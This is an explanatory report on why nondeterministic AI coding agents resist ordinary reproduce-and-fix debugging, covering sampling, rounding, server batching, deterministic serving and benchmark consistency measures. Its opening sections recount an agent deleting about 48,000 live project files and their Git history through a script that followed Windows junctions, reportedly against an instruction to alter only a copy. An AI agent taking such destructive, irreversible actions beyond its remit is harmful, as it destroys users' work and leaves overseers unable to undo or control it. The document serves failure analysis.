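# Nondeterministic AI agents and the limits of reproduce-and-fix failure analysis

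## How engineers reproduce and fix a failure, and why an agent's failure resists it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, calls a tool such as a command line or a file editor, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. Agents are nondeterministic, meaning that the same prompt, tools and files can lead to different behaviour between runs. This complicates failure analysis, the engineering practice of working out why something went wrong and keeping it from happening again. Software engineers normally start by reproducing the fault, but an agent that did damage on one run may finish the same task without problems on the next.

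### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post had disappeared by the time TechRadar covered it on 25 September in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Only a few press accounts remain, and most rely on the developer's own analysis.

The agent's wider job was to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Most of the tasks went well, but the failure happened while the agent was rebuilding a testing environment. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account of the sequence in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the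 project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to clear the old copy first.

The mirror contained 614 Windows directory junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder somewhere else on the disk. By the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions themselves alone but continued into the folders beneath them and erased the contents of the working project. The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counts the other 48,218 as live. The deletion also reached the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps the project's local history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The agent sent a message admitting that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

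Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, also blames a script that failed to recognise certain Windows links, but it relies on the same developer, so it adds little evidence. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had explicitly told the agent to change only the copy. That detail is missing from the fuller accounts, so it deserves some caution. If the instruction was given, the agent may well have been trying to comply, since the script targeted the copy and the links led out of it.

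Nobody has publicly reported running the task again. An exact rerun may no longer be possible, because the first run destroyed the project files and Git history it would have to start from.

Even without a rerun, engineers can separate the standing conditions from the other factors in this failure. A standing condition is a lasting feature of the system or its surroundings that makes a failure possible or more likely. The junctions and the agent's write access to the live files were both standing conditions. Antipov points out that Claude Code's documentation describes a sandbox, a mode that limits which files a command can touch, but that the built-in version does not support Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's layer for running Linux. The missing remote copy was a standing condition for a different consequence, since it played no part in the deletion but made it much harder to undo.

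A trigger is the particular event or choice that turns a standing condition into a failure on one run. Here the standing condition was the junctions in the mirror, which could have sat there for months without harm. The trigger was the agent's decision to write and launch a deletion script that did not stop at junctions.

Some outside evidence supports treating junctions as a standing condition. The page cc-safe-setup, by the author of a tool for Claude Code users, lists an earlier report in which Claude followed a junction from a project subfolder and deleted a user's entire home directory. The same page lists a cleanup that removed 3,467 files with a single command, and that entry doesn't mention a junction. So broad write access looks dangerous by itself, and junctions add another way for it to cause damage. These are collected complaints, with no count of the times Claude Code handled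 a junction properly, so they can't show how often broad write access and junctions together lead to damage.

### The loop that works on ordinary programs

Engineers usually deal with a software failure in five steps. The cleanup script is a good example because, unlike the agent, it was an ordinary program. Suppose an engineer has a copy of the script and a spare Windows machine.

1. Reproduce the failure. The engineer makes a throwaway folder, puts in it a junction to a second folder full of dummy files, runs the script on the first folder, and watches the dummy files vanish. The assumption is that the fault follows from inputs the engineer can restore, so that the same script and the same folders produce the same loss every time.

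2. Isolate it by changing one thing at a time. With an ordinary folder in place of the junction, the script deletes nothing outside its target. The engineer concludes that the junction made the difference, which is sound only if everything else stayed the same between the two runs.

3. Identify the root cause, the condition whose removal should stop the failure from recurring. In the script it is presumably the routine that descends into each subfolder without checking whether the path leads through a link. An engineer who looks for such a routine is taking for granted that the cause is a lasting thing with a location.

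4. Change it. The engineer adds the missing check. This is worth doing only if the repaired part is also the part that will run next time.

5. Confirm the repair with a test that failed before and passes now. The engineer runs the script on the throwaway folder once more and the dummy files survive. One failure before and one pass after are enough here, provided that the test gives the same verdict whenever the code is the same.

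The script meets all five assumptions well enough, but the agent that wrote it does not. The agent produced the script for one job. On another run it might write a script that checks for junctions, use a deletion command that leaves the linked folders alone, or ask the developer before deleting anything. Even a perfect repair of the September script would not change the next script the agent writes.

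Programmers have long complained that even ordinary software has "flaky" tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the code. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare agent tests to these in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. Flakiness is a minor nuisance in most software, but they call nondeterminism one of the most fundamental obstacles to testing an agent reliably, because the variation lies in the part of the system that makes the decisions.

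### A run as one draw from many

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. An action, such as a command to delete a folder, is a string of tokens, so the action is also a draw from a probability distribution. (Sampling is one source of variation among several, and the hardware and the outside world contribute too.)

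Let s be the state, meaning everything the agent has to go on at a given step, including its instructions, its earlier messages and the tool results so far. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The tool then returns a result, which becomes part of the next state, and the agent samples its next action from the policy. A run is one complete execution of the task, and y is its outcome, in the simplest case either failure or no failure.

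If the tools always respond to the same action in the same way, the probability of one particular run is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

The failure rate p is the total probability of all possible runs that end in the failure under study. It is the share of runs under stated conditions that an engineer should expect to fail in that way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after finding that the existing script cannot refresh the mirror, the agent writes its own deletion script on 40% of runs, and that a quarter of those scripts follow junctions into live files. Then p is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. This figure depends on both the agent's policy and its surroundings. The trigger, writing the script, belongs to the policy because the agent does it on some runs and not on others. The junctions belong to the surroundings, and removing them would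 reduce p for this failure to zero even if the agent wrote exactly the same scripts.

Real runs have far more branching points than this. Huo and colleagues describe the loop as lasting dozens or hundreds of steps, and runs in which an agent resolves a reported problem in a software project often exceed 40 steps. A flawed step near the start can affect every later one and become visible only at the end. Two runs that differ by one early choice may soon have little in common, with different files open and different plans under way, and by then an engineer can't line them up step by step.

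A failed run is therefore one draw from a large set of possible runs. It establishes little more than that p is above zero under that day's conditions. Claude Code might delete the live files on half of all such requests or on one in ten thousand. The September reports are compatible with either rate, and an engineer would want to respond differently to each.

### Why ten clean reruns prove little

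The obvious remedy is to run the task again several times. Suppose the failure rate really is 10%, and that the engineer can restore the starting conditions and make each rerun independent of the others. Each rerun then passes with probability 0.9, and all ten pass with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

An engineer can reasonably close a bug report about an ordinary program after failing to reproduce the problem, but an agent with a real fault may pass every rerun. If the agent fails 10% of the time, ten reruns will all pass about one time in three. If it fails 1% of the time, all ten will pass about 90% of the time.

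The same arithmetic applies to the rest of the loop. If an agent fails on 10% of runs, an engineer who rewords the prompt and then sees a clean run has learned very little, because the old wording also had a 90% chance of producing one. A pass on the final test is equally weak evidence, even if the test failed before, since it would pass nine times out of ten with no repair. The number of runs an engineer needs depends on how rare the failure is.

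The root cause also becomes harder to find. Huo and colleagues write that developers may be unable to tell whether a failed run came from a real defect, chance in sampling, the environment, or a mixture of these.

A failure can be both a defect and an accident of sampling, because a policy with an appreciable probability of wiping out a project is defective even on runs that go well.

A second deletion shows the practical difficulty. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, and returned from lunch to find his autumn syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes gone. They were recovered through Dropbox's version history. Nobody has disclosed which model or interface was involved, and Cross leaves open whether Claude misread the instruction, its file-handling tools had a bug, or its permissions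 were broader than Baude intended. An engineer would test these explanations one at a time in an ordinary program, but testing any of them in an agent means comparing two failure rates, and a single run under each condition gives almost no evidence about either rate.

Changing the cause is also difficult, because a model has no line of code for following junctions that an engineer could edit. Engineers can reword the prompt, retrain the model or replace a tool, but each of these may alter the probability of the bad action without reducing it to zero. Standing conditions are easier to handle. An engineer can list the junctions in a folder or withdraw write access without running the agent, and Cross recommends withdrawing write access over relying on instructions in the prompt.

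The transcript of a failed run, if someone has kept it, contains the messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. Huo and colleagues want testing and debugging to start from the transcript, since many failures show up nowhere else. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* lists nondeterminism as one of the things "making reproduction difficult", and presents a program that searches a failed transcript for the "critical failure step", the first error from which the run could not recover. In the September case, that step was probably the launch of the script. Finding it would identify what triggered the failure in that run, but would not show how often the agent makes the same choice or whether a proposed change would make it rarer.

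When an agent fails on some runs and not others by chance, what can engineers do instead of reproducing the failure, isolating its cause and confirming the fix? Are such failures a new kind, or a familiar kind that is harder to study?

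## Why the same agent acts differently on identical inputs

An agent's policy, π(a|s), and the states it encounters can both change between two runs that look identical to the engineer. The model samples tokens at random, and rounding errors shift the policy's probabilities slightly from one request to the next. The state changes whenever a file or web page changes. The model's provider can also replace the model or alter its instructions without notice. Different people control these sources of variation, and an engineer trying to repeat a failed run can remove only some of them.

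### Sampling

For each token it could write next, a language model computes a score, the logit. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the probability of token i as

exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

where yᵢ is the token's logit, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that usually belongs to whoever calls the model.

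Suppose an agent has to update an old copy of a project, and its next command can begin with only three tokens. The logits here are invented.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| ask | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| delete | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and each token's probability is its share of their total, 11.11. Halving the temperature doubles every exponent, so the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the leading token's probability rises from about 67% to 87%.

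A lower temperature therefore makes the most likely token even more likely, whether that token is good or bad. If "copy" and "delete" swapped logits, the same temperature change would raise the chance of deletion from 66.5% to 86.7%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. The agent in the table would then never delete, while the agent with the swapped logits would delete every time.

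Engineers can keep the randomness but make it repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting value from which a generator computes its sequence of random numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence. Each draw is a number between 0 and 1, and each token is assigned part of that range. At T = 1, a draw below 0.665 selects "copy", a draw from 0.665 to 0.910 selects "ask", and a higher draw selects "delete". A fixed seed repeats the choice only if the tokens' ranges are exactly the same and the request receives the same number as before.

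Neither condition holds automatically on a shared server. A request can change position in the batch that the server is processing, and may then receive a random number meant for another request. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tying the random number generator's state to the request. Some services don't let users set a seed. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) tested how well models find patient details in medical notes, using Amazon's Bedrock Converse service, which allowed a temperature of zero but offered no seed setting.

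### Rounding and server load

Temperature zero removes the random draw, so it ought to make a model repeat itself. In practice it often doesn't, because of the way computers add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits and a scale, and they round after each operation. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave an extreme example, in which 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

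(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

On the first line, rounding removes the 0.1 before the subtraction. Rounding errors inside a language model are usually much smaller, but the model computes every logit through long chains of sums, and the common number format BF16 keeps only two or three significant digits. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result.

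The order of addition changes because a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When one request is alone on the GPU (the processor that runs the model), the software splits its sum between two units that would otherwise be partly idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, each unit already has enough work, so it adds one request's numbers from left to right.

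Identical inputs can produce different results mainly because the load on the server varies. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the explanation many engineers had given, that a GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical bits every time, and a typical server given exactly the same set of requests also returns the same results.

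The same prompt can produce different text even when nothing else is in the batch. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports this for Qwen3-8B, run with the default attention software on an Nvidia H100. At the 280th step, one logit came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625, which reversed the order of the two leading tokens. Neighbouring BF16 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could account for the change.

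Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, asking for 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

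Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested whether a model's answers stay correct when the hardware and batch size change. They ran four small open models with greedy decoding on mathematics and programming tests, under 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning. In BF16, the standard deviation across set-ups on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 contest was 9.15 percentage points for its accuracy, or nearly three problems, and about 9,200 tokens for the length of its answers. Both fell to zero on this test when the team used 32-bit numbers, which carry far more digits than BF16.

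Models that reason at length seem especially likely to vary on identical inputs, partly because their two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The researchers deliberately changed the hardware, so their results show what can happen when an engineer reruns a task on another machine. Two requests sent an hour apart to the same service might differ less.

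Atil and colleagues tested hosted services as a customer would see them. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed, and repeated each condition ten times. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. Their better-known figure of 70 points is the gap between a best and a worst case compiled from all ten runs, and no two runs were that far apart. The best case counts a question as right if any run answered it correctly, and the worst case counts it as wrong if any run missed it. On college mathematics, Mixtral-8x7B had a best case of 75% and a worst case of 3%. Zhao and colleagues later overstated the figure by describing it as a gap between observed outcomes.

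The models in that study are now old, and the researchers could not determine why the services varied. However, one of the models, Llama-3-8B, gave identical results when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual serving optimisations, which is consistent with the batching explanation.

Qi and colleagues took 188 queries from a standard test of tool use and changed only the other requests in the batch. The model wrote a different tool call for two of the queries. The sample is small, but the result shows that other users' requests can change what an agent does.

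Customers of a closed model cannot see or set the batch size. An engineer with a downloadable model can process requests one at a time, which is much slower, but also has to keep the machine and its software unchanged. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the other things that change the low-level arithmetic.

### The agent's surroundings

A model with stable arithmetic would still act differently if it read something different. Engineers often call two runs identical because the prompt, model and tools are the same, even though the tools can return different results. For example, a web page may have changed between runs. The date often appears in an agent's instructions or in the files it lists, so a rerun the next day starts from slightly different text.

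Some differences between runs are easy to overlook. Several programming tools list the contents of a folder in no guaranteed order, and an agent may open a different file first if the order changes. A command that normally takes 29 seconds may exceed a 30-second limit on a busy machine, and the agent then reads an error message instead of a result. Colleagues and other agents also edit shared files while the agent works.

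In the notation π(a|s), these changes affect the state s and can leave the policy π unchanged, so setting the temperature to zero does not remove them. An engineer can remove most of them in a test environment by restoring a copy of the disk, fixing the clock and serving saved web pages. This is rarely possible on a live system, because the engineer can't make other users repeat the same actions at the same times.

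The agent also changes its surroundings. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, point out that choosing a different tool may modify outside resources, and that there is often no general way to undo a step when work is spread over several systems.

### Changes by the provider

An agent's behaviour also changes when its provider updates the model, the hidden instructions that come before the user's prompt, or the software that serves the model. In a coding agent, the program that runs the loop and describes the tools to the model receives its own updates, which can change behaviour too.

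*PromptResponse* (2026), a paper on prompts for coding tasks, reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4's accuracy at tasks such as recognising prime numbers had changed over time. Providers now commonly let customers pin a dated version of a model, and OpenAI has promised not to "make changes that impact the outputs" of a pinned model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes this promise and adds that nobody has yet shown how far it holds in practice.

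The same team tried to repeat published research that relied on OpenAI's models. Out of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024, 18 used those models and seemed to supply usable code and data. Only five were complete enough to run. The team could not fully reproduce any of the five, but it partly reproduced two. Changes in the models cannot explain all of these failures, because 13 of the 18 attempts failed on missing or broken material before the model's behaviour could matter.

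Sampling and rounding make individual runs vary but leave the failure rate stable, so an engineer can average over their effects by running the task many times. A provider update can change the failure rate itself. If a provider changed the model on Tuesday, an engineer could get a good estimate of Wednesday's rate from a thousand reruns that day but may learn very little from them about a failure on Monday.

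Only the provider can prevent changes to a closed model. Customers can pin a version, where the service allows it, and record the exact name and date. Users of open models can keep the model itself from changing by downloading the weights.

### How small differences grow over a long run

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured what happens to a text after its first changed token. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer 350 requests one at a time, and then answer the same requests in batches under a moderate load. The two versions of an answer usually agreed for hundreds of tokens. Once a single token differed they drifted apart quickly, and for most requests the next stretch of matching tokens had a length close to zero. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model was now continuing a different text. (The comparison counts tokens, so the same point in other words also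 counts as a difference.)

In an agent, a difference in one token also spreads through tool calls, because it may produce a different command and therefore a different result.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful choice, and that the steps are independent. It gets through n steps without harm with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful choice is

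1 − 0.999ⁿ.

A risk that looks negligible at each step becomes serious over a long task, reaching about 4% after 40 steps, 18% after 200 and 63% after 1,000.

The steps of a real run are almost certainly not independent. Most of them, such as reading a file, carry hardly any risk, and an agent that has settled on a bad plan will probably follow it for many steps. Suppose instead that one run in ten enters a stage of clearing out old files, where each step carries a 1% risk, while the other nine runs carry none. The average risk per step is still 0.1%. But the chance that a run of 200 steps does harm is now

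0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) ≈ 8.7%,

or about half the earlier figure, and all the damage falls on a tenth of the runs.

Dependence between steps can't push the figure much above 18%, because the chance of at least one harmful choice is never more than the sum of the chances at each step, here 200 × 0.1%, or 20%. That limit assumes that the risk averages 0.1% per step over a long run. An engineer who measured it on short tasks may have missed the later steps, where mistakes have piled up and the risk could be higher.

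Differences can also disappear. An agent may notice a mistake when a test fails, and two different programs can do the same job equally well. Mandl and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should ask which differences persist into later work, rather than whether two outputs are identical. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a rough indication of how often differences persist in short tasks. They ran the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding and changed only the load on the server. The text changed on 790 problems (about 60%), but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%). Different texts tend to reach the same result when a problem has one correct answer. Deleting files does not bring diverging runs back together, and researchers have to measure agents directly to learn how far whole runs diverge.

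### What it costs to make a model repeat itself

The direct way to prevent rounding differences is to fix the order of addition. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel adds in the same order for every batch size. It is somewhat slower because it can no longer divide the work to suit the current load.

vLLM and SGLang, two open programs for serving models, both offer modes built on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, which introduced SGLang's version in September 2025, also describes a seed for each request, so that draws repeat even above temperature zero. Over 50 trials of the same test, normal SGLang produced as many as 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode always produced one. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, because it is markedly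 slower.

Three systems from 2026 try to avoid most of that cost.

- LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens in the fast, variable way, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size, which always add in the same order. If a token doesn't match, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from the last token that did. Only requests that ask for determinism pay for the check.
- CoRun reads each prompt on its own. While generating answers it fills the batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size, 256 in the published tests, so the kernels always see the same shape. This works well on a busy server. With one active request and more than 64 places to fill, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels.
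- Detent keeps the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and stops the server from switching between them as the load changes. Its developers tune the fixed choice to the expected traffic, and a poor match can make it much slower.

| Remedy | Reported cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers | vLLM's normal mode |
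| SGLang's deterministic mode, LMSYS | 34% slower on average | SGLang's normal mode |
| LLM-42, Gond and colleagues | 911 tokens per second instead of 931, with one request in 11 deterministic | SGLang's normal mode |
| CoRun, Zhao and colleagues | 32.6 milliseconds instead of 19.4 for one generation step | Standard kernels |
| Detent, Xin and colleagues | 4% to 17% more time per token | Normal modes of vLLM and SGLang |

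These figures come from different models, machines and loads, so the table is not a ranking. The slowdown from SGLang's deterministic mode, for example, depends heavily on the conditions. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% on a model with 8 billion parameters, while Xin and colleagues tested larger models across several GPUs and found that the mode took between 1.59 and 6.34 times as long per token as normal. Still, the overhead of determinism appears to have fallen a good deal since September 2025.

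CoRun guarantees the same output only for the same prompt, seed, model, hardware and software, and the older deterministic modes don't always achieve even that. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, both vLLM's mode and SGLang's failed some comparisons of every kind. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, passed all of them and has a machine-checked proof, but it runs more slowly than the normal modes.

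An engineer investigating an agent built on a closed model can't use deterministic serving unless the provider enables it. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it was still largely confined to debugging and verification. These systems also control only the model's calculations. If a web page changes between two runs, even a deterministic model receives different input and may respond differently.

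### Why determinism is not reliability

If an engineer fixes the seed, serves the model deterministically, pins its version and freezes the agent's environment, a failed run will fail in exactly the same way each time it is repeated. This is useful because reproducing a failure is the first step of ordinary debugging. But these controls only make the agent repeat its answer to that exact input, and the answer may be wrong.

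Qin and colleagues define a system as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws always produce bit-identical logits. They note that a system can meet this definition and still produce the wrong logits or tokens. Determinism also doesn't seem to make models more accurate. In Xin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved between 93.7% and 94.0% of the mathematics problems in SGLang's normal mode, depending on the load, and 93.6% in the deterministic mode.

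Small changes to the input can still alter what a deterministic agent does. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, a change of 0.125 in one logit altered the rest of an answer. Rewording a request, renaming a folder or adding a blank line changes the calculation far more. So a deterministic agent that leaves a project intact when the user writes "refresh the mirror" might delete it every time the user writes "please refresh the mirror".

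A deterministic agent's failures depend on the input rather than on chance in each run. If an agent that deletes live files on 10% of runs is made deterministic, it may well still delete files on about 100 of 1,000 requests that differ only in trivial details. Those same 100 requests will now fail every time. A developer who tests one of the other 900 will never see a failure, however often they repeat the test.

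This also limits what an engineer can learn about a repair from a deterministic rerun. If the engineer adds a sentence to the prompt to forbid the deletion, the agent receives a new input. A clean run afterwards may mean that the sentence worked, or that the extra words happened to move this request out of the tenth that fail. The engineer can tell which only by trying many variations of the task.

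## How much agent runs vary, and what kind of variation it is

An engineer trying to reproduce an agent's failure needs to know how likely the same task is to fail again. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare agents, usually report the share of all runs that succeeded instead. Two agents with the same score can be very different to debug, because one may fail on the same few tasks every time while the other fails occasionally on all of them. Researchers can tell the two apart only by running each task several times.

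### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Pass^k is the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. It suits a company that needs its agent to get every case right. Yao and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated customers who want refunds or changes to bookings. Pass@k, an older measure from programming tests, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is useful when a programmer can try several solutions and keep one that works.

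If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, then

pass^k = average of pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p)ᵏ

where both averages run over the tasks. At k = 1 the two measures both equal the ordinary success rate.

Suppose an erratic agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
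|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| Chance that a failed run fails again | 10% | 100% |

The last row matters most for debugging. If q = 1 − p is the failure rate on a task, the chance that a failed task fails again when rerun is the average of q² across tasks divided by the average of q. An engineer can reproduce the steady agent's failures at will and change one thing at a time, as with an ordinary program. The erratic agent passes nine reruns in ten, and no task stands out as the one to investigate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw the same contrast and say that only failures on a fixed set of tasks allow "targeted debugging".

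A published success rate rarely shows whether an agent fails a few tasks consistently or many tasks occasionally. In *CONTRACTBENCH*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can reuse things like temporary web links before they expire and without changing a character. They ran each of 38 models three times on each of 33 tasks, at temperature 0. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 77 of its 99 runs. With 22 failures, it could have failed seven tasks all three times and an eighth once, or 22 tasks once each.

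Researchers estimate pass^k as the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run passed. If an agent passes a task on seven of eight runs, 21 of the 28 possible pairs contain two passes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 75%. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, points out that this figure is a probability for new runs only if the runs are independent and the setup stays fixed.

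Repeating one task also misses failures that depend on the task's details. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) therefore used a different instance each time, such as ten different incidents of the same type. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of instances but handled all ten for only 40.6% of the task types. This kind of test could reveal input-dependent failures even in a deterministic agent, such as one that fails only when the user adds "please".

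### What repeated runs show

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and work with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench. Their score for outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This value is 1 for a task the agent always or never completes and 0 for one it completes half the time. The steady agent above would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64.

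Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and newer models were not reliably more consistent even though accuracy had risen steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs can vary more.

The team set the temperature to zero in order to isolate sources of variation other than sampling. This was not fully possible, because reasoning models don't offer the setting, and the GAIA agents also read web pages that can change. The team also left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, in which other researchers had found errors. Such errors matter here, since a wrong answer key produces a failure that repeats perfectly and has nothing to do with the agent. (An early preprint misstated the consistency calculation, so its figures are best avoided.)

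Several benchmarks from 2026 report how many tasks had mixed results, with at least one success and at least one failure. Three of them ran each task three times and got strikingly similar figures:

- 28.0% of model–task pairs in *ScienceIDE* (2026), which uses scientific software.
- 30.6% of 876 pairs in *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), where agents carry out aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit.
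- 33 of 107 tasks, or 31%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *ORAgentBench* (2026), which sets planning and optimisation problems.

Three runs are too few to show all the variation, and studies with more runs per task find more mixed results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), for example, ran 507 business tasks 20 times each.

| Agent and benchmark | Runs per task | Never passed | Mixed | Always passed |
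|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *ORAgentBench* | 3 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| Opus, *Bank-World* | 8 | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Gemini, *Bank-World* | 8 | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, *One Success Isn't Reliability* | 20 | 15% | 76% | 9% |

The *Bank-World* rows cover only 25 tasks, but they show how much pass@k and pass^k can differ. Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for Opus, but it solved none of them all eight times. Similarly, on the larger benchmark, Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 of the models tested, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%.

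Real agents fall between completely erratic and completely steady. In *AeroCopilotBench*, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash both succeeded on about 59% of runs. A completely erratic agent with that success rate would have a pass^3 of about 20%, and a completely steady one would have about 59%. Qwen3.7-max had 50.7% and gemini-3.5-flash had 42.5%, so both were closer to steady, and qwen3.7-max more so.

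The same agent can also be steady on one kind of work and erratic on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical tasks, sorts its tasks into three groups. In one group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it either passed a task all three times or failed it all three times. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on that group and steadier on another, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model's consistency on a general benchmark holds for the task that failed.

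### Where runs diverge

A run's outcome doesn't show where it diverged from other runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the tool calls made in each run. Six models each did 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The temperature was 1.0, and the simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

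Yagubyan scored the similarity of two runs by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Identical sequences score 1, and the average was 0.87. The arguments an agent passes to a tool, such as a search phrase or a date, matched less well, with an average of 0.69. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but filled in the arguments differently. Their final messages were word-for-word identical less than 5% of the time.

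When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan recommends comparing an agent's first two tool calls with a reference run to catch most of the variation without comparing entire runs. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so most differences had to appear early. The result may not hold for a coding agent that works for hundreds of steps.

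Agents whose tool sequences varied more also made more errors. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task by how similar their ten sequences were. The more consistent combinations were correct on 90.2% of runs, and the less consistent ones on 61.2%. Differences in tool arguments were not significantly related to correctness.

Yagubyan infers from this that a run that departs from the usual sequence is nearly three times as likely to fail. The data don't show that, because they compare combinations of model and task, and a hard or vague task could make an agent both less consistent and less accurate. The finding that differences in arguments are harmless also depends on the tasks. Rewording a search phrase rarely matters, but changing the argument of a delete command can delete the wrong folder.

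### The same mistake or a different one

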